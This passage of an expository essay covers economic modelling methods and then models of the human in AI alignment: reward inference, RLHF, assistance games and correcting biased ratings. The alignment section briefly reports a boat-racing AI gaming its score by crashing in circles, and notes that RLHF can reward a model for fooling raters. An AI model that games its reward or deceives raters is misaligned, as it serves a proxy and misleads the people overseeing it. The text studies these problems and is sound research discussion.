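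The method solved Krusell and Smith's model in 55 seconds. It took about 75 seconds to solve a model of borrowing and lending that the organizers of an earlier comparison of methods had dropped because no team could solve it. Yang and colleagues say that they are not describing how people really learn, and that the method meets the first and third criteria but not the second.

Their results for Krusell and Smith's model closely match the rational solution. This gives the as-if defense some support, because households that look only at prices behave much as if they had forecast the whole distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the distribution affects a household's budget only through prices, so under rational expectations the full path of prices contains everything the household needs. But Krusell and Smith's model is an easy test, because average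 wealth already predicted the future almost perfectly in it. The match is therefore weak evidence about economies in which a crisis depends on who owes money to whom.

### Keeping rational expectations

Andreas Schaab, who worked on that method, also helped develop one that keeps rational expectations. In *Equilibrium World Models*, Schaab and Scheidegger (2026) accept that the assumption demands a lot of households, but treat this as a problem for the modeler to solve. A neural network learns to compress the wealth distribution into eight numbers, on which the households' decisions depend. The program then checks those decisions against the exact equations for the full distribution. The eight numbers are a computational tool, and Schaab and Scheidegger do not claim that real people use them.

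They compared this summary with two alternatives, running each from ten random starting points. All three passed the same accuracy check. They then measured how far the resulting wealth distribution was from an independently computed one, on a scale from zero (identical) to one.

| What households' decisions depend on | Distance from the independent solution |
|---|---|
| Full histogram (200 numbers) | 0.69 |
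| Five statistics chosen by hand, including average wealth and inequality | 0.26 |
| Eight learned numbers | 0.13 |

If the method works as well on larger models, it answers much of Moll's complaint about computing, but it doesn't make the assumption more believable. The comparison lends some support to his doubts about realism, because a program with the full histogram and the correct equations still settled on the wrong distribution of wealth.

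### Agent-based models

Agent-based models depart much further from the ideal agent. The modeler writes a rule for each kind of household, firm and bank, then simulates how they interact. Besides rational expectations, these models typically drop optimization and market clearing, which Moll keeps. Without market clearing, firms can be left with unsold goods, and people who want jobs can fail to find them. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), written from a physicist's point of view, describes such models as useful for showing how an economy adjusts after a shock. A model that assumes equilibrium can't show whether the economy would ever reach it.

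In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of Austria with millions of simulated people and firms. They set it up with data from national accounts, the census and business records. In tests on data they had not used to build it, the model forecast about as well as a standard statistical model and a standard model with optimizing agents. This was a notable success because economists had long considered agent-based models unsuitable for forecasting.

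The usual objection is that the modeler has too many free choices. An optimizing firm sets the price that maximizes its profit, so the modeler can't choose the price. Without optimization, the modeler has to decide how much a firm cuts its price when goods go unsold, how soon it lays off workers, and how banks choose which borrowers to refuse. With enough such choices, a model can reproduce almost any past data.

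Forecasting new data, as Poledna and colleagues did, is one good answer. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* instead uses very simple models and looks for results, such as crises, that appear across a wide range of parameter settings. This shows that crises can arise from within an economy, but not that any particular crisis did. Neither approach fully answers the Lucas critique, because when the government changes its policy, firms may change a pricing rule that had given good forecasts for years.

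## Measuring what a more realistic model gains and loses

Critics of the more realistic models often complain that a model with enough free parameters can fit almost anything, and defenders reply that these models predict better. Economists can now quantify both claims. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes three measures: completeness, restrictiveness and portability.

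### Completeness

People disagree about what a gamble is worth, so no model that sees only the odds and the prizes can predict every answer. Completeness allows for this by comparing a model with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. It is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive prediction that the model delivers:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

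where each $E$ is an average squared error.

Suppose two people say what they would pay for two gambles. For a 50% chance of $100, one says $35 and the other says $45. For a 10% chance of $100, one says $10 and the other says $20. The naive prediction for each gamble is its expected value, and the best possible prediction is the average of the two answers.

| Prediction | Even chance of $100 | 10% chance of $100 | Average squared error |
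|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $50 | $10 | 87.5 |
| Expected utility, best fit | $44.14 | $6.61 | 68.8 |
| Probability weighting, best fit | $40 | $15 | 25 |
| Average answer | $40 | $15 | 25 |

The expected utility model has one free parameter, the curvature of a power function. Its completeness is

$$\frac{87.5 - 68.8}{87.5 - 25} \approx 0.30$$

It does badly because a single curve can't explain why people are cautious about the first gamble and eager for the second. A model that weights probabilities explains both choices, and its completeness here is 1.

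Real data show a similar gap. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) used 25 gambles from a Swiss experiment and measured errors on answers not used for fitting. The naive error was 98.3 and the best achievable error was 61.9. Prospect theory had an error of 63.8, a completeness of 0.95, while expected utility had a completeness of only 0.18.

### Restrictiveness

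The perfect score in the small example is worth nothing. The weighting formula that Fudenberg and colleagues use has two parameters, $\delta$ and $\gamma$, and sets the odds implied by a weight $w$ to

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \delta \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}$$

For an even chance the right side is $\delta$, and for a 10% chance it is $\delta/9^{\gamma}$. A researcher can therefore choose $\delta$ to match any answer to the first gamble and then choose $\gamma$ to match any lower answer to the second. The model would have fit just as well if people had said $90 and $2. Expected utility is easier to refute, because under that model someone who values the even chance at $40 must value the 10% chance at about $4.77.

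Restrictiveness measures how much conceivable behavior a model rules out before anyone looks at the data. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Invent a random set of answers that obeys some basic rules. For gambles, each answer must lie between the two prizes, and a plainly better gamble can't get a lower value.
2. Find the parameters that bring the model closest to these answers.
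3. Divide the remaining error by the error of the naive prediction.
4. Repeat many times and take the average.

A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random behavior no better than the naive prediction does. The common form of prospect theory has four parameters, three of which matter for gains. It scored 0.29 in the 2020 draft and 0.28 in a later version that Liang cites, so its error on random answers was less than a third of the naive prediction's error. Its success with real answers to two-outcome gambles is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a completeness of 0.95 suggests. With three-outcome gambles the score rose to 0.50, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

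The scores depend on the distribution used to draw the random answers. When Fudenberg and colleagues changed it slightly, the score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. They consider this variation small, but it is too large for a difference of a few hundredths to mean much.

### What another parameter costs

Adding a free parameter never worsens a model's best fit, because the researcher can always set the parameter to the value that gives back the old model. The same is true for every random set of answers. If $\Theta$ contains the old model's possible parameter values and $\Theta'$ contains those and more, then

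$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta'} d(f_\theta, f) \le \min_{\theta \in \Theta} d(f_\theta, f)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's predictions $f_\theta$ and some behavior $f$. The average error on random behavior therefore stays the same or falls, and so does restrictiveness. (An extra parameter can still worsen predictions of new cases by adding variance.)

The useful question is how much of one a researcher gives up for the other. Fudenberg and colleagues compared four versions of prospect theory:

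| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of value (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Curvature of value, one for weighting | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Two for weighting | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The version with two weighting parameters is both more complete and more restrictive than the other two-parameter version, a difference that counting parameters would not reveal. Adding curvature to it raises completeness by only 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20. For gambles like these, most of prospect theory's advantage comes from modeling how people treat probabilities.

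A more realistic model can sometimes be both more accurate and more restrictive. In a test on 466 simple games, a model of a level-1 player who makes quantal-response mistakes was more restrictive and predicted people's first moves better than a model in which players reason to different depths without such mistakes.

Both measures let the researcher pick the best-fitting parameters after seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, objects that everyone who holds a theory already has expectations about its parameters. Economists who use prospect theory, for example, expect the value function to be nearly straight and small probabilities to get extra weight, and these expectations are part of what they claim. She drew parameters at random from the range found in earlier studies and used them to predict the Swiss answers without any fitting.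 Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than they expected, kept 3%.

The parameter ranges from earlier studies also exclude most of the behavior that the formulas alone allow. Within these ranges, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. This supports prospect theory more strongly than a good fit would, although using other people's estimates reduced its completeness by a third, which is a substantial loss.

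### Portability

Einsiedler's test comes close to the third measure, portability, which is how well a model fitted in one setting predicts in another. For example, an insurer might know what customers in Illinois will pay for one set of policies and want to predict what Californians will pay for a different set.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) collected answers about two-outcome gambles from 44 groups of subjects in 14 papers. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two general-purpose algorithms. These were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees that each sort gambles into groups with yes-or-no questions, and kernel regression, which predicts answers mainly from the answers to similar gambles.

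They first trained and tested each method within the same pool. The algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

They then trained each method on one pool and used it to predict another, for every possible pair of pools. The table gives the range, in dollars, that contains the middle 90% of the errors.

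| Method | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 | 16.41 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 | 15.99 |
| Random forest | 2.71 | 31.39 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 | 33.62 |

If new pools resemble the old ones no less than the old ones resemble each other, the error for a new pair will fall in this range with a probability of at least

$$0.9 \times \frac{43}{45} = 0.86$$

The correction is there because the new pool was not among the 44.

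The high ends of the algorithms' ranges are about twice those of the economic models. The difference comes mostly from the algorithms' bad cases. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, but rarely by much, and when it lost, its error was sometimes many times larger than prospect theory's.

Expected utility was the least accurate method within a pool, but it lost the least accuracy when Andrews and colleagues applied it to a new one. In 95% of the pairs, its error was at most 1.3 times what it would have been if fitted directly to the new pool. For prospect theory, the figure was 1.8.

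### New people or new gambles

The algorithms seem to have predicted worse than the economic models because the gambles changed, rather than because they had learned quirks of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues checked this with 30 of the pools, which came from a study that used almost the same 28 gambles in 30 countries. When only the people changed, the algorithms' errors were about the same as the economic models'. When the researchers combined the data from all the countries, trained each method on one gamble and tested it on another, the economic models' advantage was even larger than in the main comparison.

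A small example that Andrews and colleagues give explains why. Someone values an even chance of $10 at $3. A power utility function fits this answer exactly with an exponent of 0.576, and so does a decision tree that says $3 for every gamble. If other people value the same gamble at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. Now take a new gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. Expected utility predicts

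$$\left(0.1 \times 20^{0.576} + 0.9 \times 10^{0.576}\right)^{1/0.576} \approx \$10.87$$

while the tree still says $3, which is $7 less than the worst possible outcome. An algorithm can do well on familiar gambles by memorizing an answer for each. For unfamiliar ones, it needs to know how the value of one gamble is related to the value of another, and this is what the economic model supplies.

In three of the pools, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. When Andrews and colleagues trained both models on one of these pools, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's. For the other pools, the ratio was about 1.4.

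These results also show that restrictiveness and portability are different. Prospect theory can fit almost any set of answers to a fixed list of two-outcome gambles, so it is not very restrictive. But once a researcher has fitted it to one list, it makes a definite prediction for every other gamble.

The algorithms were at some disadvantage in this comparison because they learned from a single pool, with mostly standard settings. The gap narrowed when they could learn from three pools. Wu (2026), one of the coauthors, calls the evidence "suggestive" in the dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics*. The evidence covers one kind of decision, and an algorithm trained on many kinds of gambles has less need to extrapolate.

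### Predicting people with less theory

Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected data of that kind in 2021, in what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to find out how much theory they needed to predict people's choices. One version kept expected utility but let the network learn a utility function of any shape. In another, the network learned prospect theory's two functions. Liang reports that the second version predicted slightly better than the first, and better than prospect theory with the usual formulas.

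A network that processed both gambles together, unconstrained by either theory, needed more data but eventually predicted better still. This suggests that how people treat a prize or a probability depends on what else is on offer, which both theories rule out. So prospect theory can be nearly complete when people price one simple gamble but fall well short when they choose between two.

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, covers far more than gambles. They further trained Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's choices so far.

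Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted their choices better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments they compared. They also tested its portability, and it still predicted well when they changed the story around a familiar task, when they added a third option to a task that had always had two, and when they gave it logical reasoning problems, which were not in its training data.

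Critics reply that a model can predict people's choices without working the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers pointed out that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with a command to always choose a particular option. Someone who understood the command would expect that option every time, but Centaur often kept predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices rather than on understanding the task.

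These are good objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but weaker ones to using it as a benchmark. It has so many parameters that a good fit is little evidence of how people think, and nobody can explain people's choices by inspecting them. But to calculate a theory's completeness, researchers only need to know the lowest achievable error. With 25 gambles and thousands of answers, they can estimate it by averaging the answers to each gamble. In a long experiment, no two people have the same history of choices, so there are no matching answers to average. A flexible model that predicts well can instead show the minimum amount by which a simpler theory could improve.

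### Turning predictions back into theory

In 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang used an algorithm in this way to study how people play a game for the first time. The best simple theory was level-1 reasoning, in which a player assumes that the opponent picks at random. Their algorithm predicted better, so they looked at the games in which it was right and the theory was wrong, and found that people were avoiding risk in them.

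Suppose an action pays $90, $0 or $30 depending on the opponent's move, and another pays $40, $35 or $30. A level-1 player who cares only about the average picks the first action, which averages $40 against $35. With a square root utility function, the averages are

$$\frac{\sqrt{90} + \sqrt{0} + \sqrt{30}}{3} \approx 5.0 \qquad \frac{\sqrt{40} + \sqrt{35} + \sqrt{30}}{3} \approx 5.9$$

and the player picks the second. Adding risk aversion to level-1 reasoning was enough to match the algorithm's accuracy, and the new model went on to predict well in other games. The old theory had been missing one familiar ingredient, and economists could read the improved version as easily as the original.

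Games in laboratory experiments may have special features that suit a theory, so Fudenberg and Liang also trained an algorithm to estimate how well level-1 reasoning would predict people's choices in any given game. They then generated new games in which level-1 reasoning should predict badly and had people play them. Its predictions were poor in these games, and people's choices followed regular patterns that another model explained better.

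Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan automated the search for anomalies like the one Allais found by hand. One of their methods starts with a choice between gambles and adjusts the odds and prizes in small steps, looking for changes that hardly affect what expected utility theory predicts but greatly affect what people choose. It rediscovered the Allais paradox and the common ratio effect, and it found violations of the theory that nobody had described before.

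The program learned from simulated choices by an agent that followed prospect theory, so we would expect it to find violations of expected utility theory that prospect theory can explain. The stronger evidence is that real people, choosing for money, also violated expected utility theory on the new examples. Finding where prospect theory itself fails requires data from people, because choices simulated from the theory cannot reveal its errors.

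Finding anomalies is easier than explaining them. Liang notes that people still did much of the interpreting in these studies, and suggests that language models might do some of it. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from several experts. They used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate a description of how people chose. According to that description, people pick the product with more favorable ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. This rule combines tallying with take-the-best. Centaur correctly predicted many choices that the rule got wrong, and in those cases people often followed the best expert even without a tie. Binz and colleagues then revised the rule to weigh both the number of favorable ratings and the best expert's rating in every choice, and the revised rule predicted about as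 well as Centaur.

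## Models of the human in AI alignment

Economists usually write down a person's goals and work out what the person will do. Alignment researchers often use reward inference, which does the reverse and works out what a person wants from their choices, ratings or corrections. They do this because it is hard to write down goals for a machine. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing around in circles.

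### From choices to goals

Reward inference has three steps:

1. Observe what the person chooses.
2. Assume a rule that links choices to goals.
3. Find the goals that make the observed choices most likely under that rule.

The goals usually take the form of a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, much as a utility function does. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown numbers, the third step is

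$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)$$

where $a_t$ is what the person did in situation $s_t$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the assumed rule gives to that action.

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on 73 of 100 mornings. If we assume that people always choose what they like best, tea and coffee must be equally good, because anyone with a preference would have the same drink every day. The usual assumption is quantal response, which alignment researchers call Boltzmann rationality. They write $\beta$ for how reliably the person picks the better option. With $\beta$ at 1, tea is worth

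$$\ln\frac{73}{27} \approx 1.0$$

more than coffee, and with $\beta$ at 2 it is worth half that. The choices don't tell us which value of $\beta$ is correct, but tea comes out ahead either way.

When an action has consequences over time, the rule compares the total future reward each action leads to. The researcher must then also assume how much the person cares about the future and what they expect to happen.

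### Learning from ratings

Developers of language models use the same rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three parts. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict the comparisons, and they then adjust the language model to earn high predicted rewards without drifting too far from where it started. The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

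$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_1 - r_2)}} = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers. The right-hand side is quantal response with two options.

The formula can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 three times out of four, and answer 2 to answer 3 equally often, the odds are 3 to 1 each time. Multiplying these odds gives 9 to 1, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer answer 1 to answer 3 nine times out of ten.

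Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. In the Linda problem, 85% of people chose the description that cannot be the more probable of the two. A reward model trained on their answers, with $\beta$ set to 1, would score the wrong answer $\ln(85/15) \approx 1.7$ points higher than the right one, and a language model trained with that reward model would learn to give the wrong answer.

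### The same behavior, opposite goals

It would be better to learn the rule that turns people's goals into behavior than to assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone is not enough to learn both the rule and the goals. They call the rule a planner, $p$, which turns a reward function $R$ into behavior $\pi$, and an observer sees only $\pi$.

Imagine a woman who takes an umbrella whenever it rains.

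| | What she wants | How she chooses | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To stay dry | Picks what serves her goal best | $p(R) = \pi$ |
| Anti-rational | To get wet | Picks what serves her goal worst | $(-p)(-R) = \pi$ |
| Rule follower | Nothing | Takes an umbrella when it rains | $p_\pi(0) = \pi$ |

An AI that believed the second explanation would try to help by hiding her umbrella. Watching her for longer would not correct the AI's mistake, because all three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

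Boltzmann rationality has the same ambiguity. The choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ times the reward, so changing the sign of both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which they can't learn from the choices alone.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The program for the anti-rational explanation is the rational one's with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple.

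The rule follower does even better by this measure. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it. The fixed rule adds almost nothing to that program. A realistic account of a person is longer because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how big the mistakes are, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

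Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point informally and call it a conjecture. But the tie between $R$ and $-R$ doesn't depend on it, and confusing the two would be the worst mistake an AI could make when inferring a person's reward function.

People rarely make that mistake about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable choice, and that an AI would need some too. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do what is better for them, is enough to rule out the woman who wants to get wet. But it leaves open exactly how people make mistakes, so any model of the human will be partly wrong.

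### When the human model is slightly wrong

A model is misspecified when it cannot represent the process that produced the data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much misspecification harms reward inference. It first proves that a human model can be almost right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

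They then proved that, under certain conditions, the damage is limited:

$$E\left[\lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, E\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

The left side is the squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed behavior $\tilde{\pi}$ is from the person's actual behavior $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving this average therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to pick vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

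The researchers also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, by trying to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behavior into their model of the player, the inferred position became more accurate. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model directly toward how people really played. A researcher who corrects one bias and misses another can't count on the same steady improvement.

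Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how wrong a model of human behavior can be while the reward inferred from it remains usable. A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any error. Boltzmann rationality is more robust, because a wrong value of $\beta$, the parameter for how consistently people choose better actions, does not change how the inferred reward ranks plans. Even when people don't fit the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward still identifies the best plans as long as people's most likely action in each situation is also their best one.

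Their later results are more worrying. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error about how much people discount the future can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone values a reward a year away at 0.95 of the same reward today. A project costs them 95,000 units of effort now and brings 100,000 in a year, so it is worth exactly nothing to them and they are indifferent to it. An observer who knows the cost but assumes a discount factor of 0.951 infers a benefit of

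$$\frac{95{,}000}{0.951} \approx 99{,}895$$

This is wrong by only 0.1%. But an AI that uses this figure with the correct discount factor will value the project at

$$0.95 \times 99{,}895 - 95{,}000 \approx -100$$

and steer the person toward an alternative that costs them 50.

The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues ask whether the inferred numbers are close to the true ones, while Skalse and Abate ask whether both sets of numbers rank plans in the same order. The ranking matters more for an AI that will act on the numbers. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, when usually many fit equally well. But Skalse and Abate's result concerns the worst case, and they suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might exclude the bad cases. Nobody has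 shown that ordinary modeling errors usually do this much damage. Still, a nearly correct model of the human does not guarantee that the inferred goals are safe to use.

### Mistakes that reveal goals

Some mistakes make a person's goals easier to infer. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better of two options every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. Under Boltzmann rationality, small mistakes are more common than large ones, so how often a person picks one option over another also shows how strongly they prefer it.

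In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers with four different sets of goals, which varied in how much the driver wanted to go fast. Drivers who planned well ahead all merged between two other cars, whatever their goals. Shortsighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. An observer who knew how far ahead the drivers planned learned about half of the information about a shortsighted driver's goals, and almost nothing about a farsighted driver's.

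An observer with the wrong model does much worse. When Chan and colleagues treated shortsighted or otherwise biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the results could be worse than keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better. The agents were simulated, so the researchers knew their goals and biases, which nobody knows for real people.

In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. According to Chan and colleagues, this was only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah's group blamed the neural network they used in place of exact planning. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect, the method also needed a starting point, such as the assumption that people are close to Boltzmann-rational.

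### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI act together and share one reward function, but at first only the person knows what it is. The AI assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants tea and a 40% chance that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so serving tea without asking is worth 0.2 on average. If asking always leads to the right drink but reduces the reward by 0.1, it is worth 0.9, so the AI asks. If the AI were 97% sure that the person wanted tea, serving it without asking would be worth 0.94 on average, so the AI would do that instead.

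*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with RLHF, which rewards a single highly rated answer and gives a language model little reason to ask questions. RLHF can also reward a model for fooling the rater. Fooling the person gains the AI nothing in an assistance game, because its reward depends on what the person really wants.

These games are hard to solve. A person who knows that the AI is watching may act partly to teach it, and the AI should take this into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) borrows an idea from behavioral game theory and cuts off this mutual reasoning after a few steps, much as level-k players do. This gives exact solutions for problems in which one step is enough to settle what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents fast methods that achieve, over time,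 about 63% of the reward of the best joint plan. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee more unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science is true.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. To train the assistant, they needed a simulated human, so they tried several kinds and compared them with five real players.

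| Model of the human | Error in predicting players' actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates players and plans ahead | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The Boltzmann-rational builder was far too good, and the pure imitator's small errors accumulated. The combination worked best. It keeps part of the ideal agent, since it still looks for actions that bring more reward.

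An assistant trained with the combined model then helped new human players. They rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained only to imitate one. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems. But in this game a blueprint defined the goal, so the computer could score every block during training. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second model judge whether the first has completed a written task, but someone would still have to write tasks that capture what people want.

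### Correcting biased ratings

Other researchers keep RLHF and change its model of the rater. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed KTO, a training method that scores answers with a value function modeled on the one in prospect theory. It needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a comparison between answers. In their tests it matched or beat methods based on comparisons. But this is weak evidence that raters follow prospect theory, because a training formula can work well for reasons unrelated to how people think. Kahneman and Tversky also fitted their functions to gambles for money, which are very different from judging answers.

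Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let $\beta$ differ from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and the method sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls as $D$ passes it. The researchers trained a model on questions about 29 kinds of bias, with three comparisons favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the correct answer. The trained model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With a fixed $\beta$, the figure was about 1.7%.

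No fixed value of $\beta$ could have worked, because if three raters in four prefer the biased answer, the reward model will score it higher, and $\beta$ affects only the size of the gap. If suspicious comparisons instead get a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the others get 0.9, one good comparison outweighs three biased ones, because 0.9 is more than three times 0.1.

The method depends heavily on the model that detects the biases. For biases that the model detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed $\beta$. For those it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The biased ratings were simulated, and every question had a known answer. With real ratings, someone has to decide which preferences are mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret people's preferences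 only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That reply is reasonable for probability errors like the one about Linda, but less so for choices like Allais's, which some philosophers defend.

### Are preferences the right target?

All of this work aims to find a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think this is a mistake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change over time and between contexts, and that people sometimes can't rank two options at all.

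Suppose raters split evenly between a frank answer and a kind one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the two answers equal rewards, so it predicts that a slightly better-written version of the frank answer would win. But if the raters find honesty and kindness hard to weigh against each other, the better writing may not change their choices. This is the old dispute about the completeness axiom, and some evidence supports the axiom's critics. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

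Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, as we expect different things of a doctor and a judge. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference, though both professions accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy.

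Defenders of preferences can reply that the target was always what people would want if they were informed and thinking clearly, not their raw choices, and that such people might want an assistant that follows good standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks, provided people are willing to trade the relevant values against each other. Negotiation has problems too, and Li warns that it may favor communities with better institutions for taking part.

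Changing the target also doesn't remove the need to model people. Developers would still have to learn what people think a good assistant does from statements and ratings, which can be biased too. In practice, the proposal may mean asking raters a different question, such as whether an answer meets an agreed standard instead of which answer they like better. The critique is most convincing against developers who treat ratings as a complete record of what matters.

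### Fallible users and competing AIs

Users might get good results even if no single AI has the right goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who consults several AIs from companies with different interests. The main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utility functions is close to the user's, apart from a constant.

In one example, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose each company cares about the patient but gets a bonus of 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its drug.

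| | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Prescribe drug B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

Company B prefers the worse drug. But the average is always 0.15 above the doctor's own value, so it ranks the drugs correctly.

Collina and colleagues proved that under this condition competition can give the user almost as much as a perfectly aligned AI would. One version of the result covers a user who doesn't act strategically, but honestly reports how good she thinks each option is as the conversation goes on and then chooses by quantal response. In every equilibrium among the companies, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, provided that such an AI could have taught her roughly what each option is worth. This version is useful because it allows for mistakes, while guarantees of this kind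 often require a perfectly rational user.

In tests on opinion polls, weighted averages of language models' answers matched people's opinions more closely than any single model did. An average with freely chosen weights can't do worse than its best member, so only the size of the improvement counts as evidence. The condition also fails when all the companies share a bias. If they all profit from keeping users talking, every weighted average of their goals will include that goal.

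## The argument for modeling advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer

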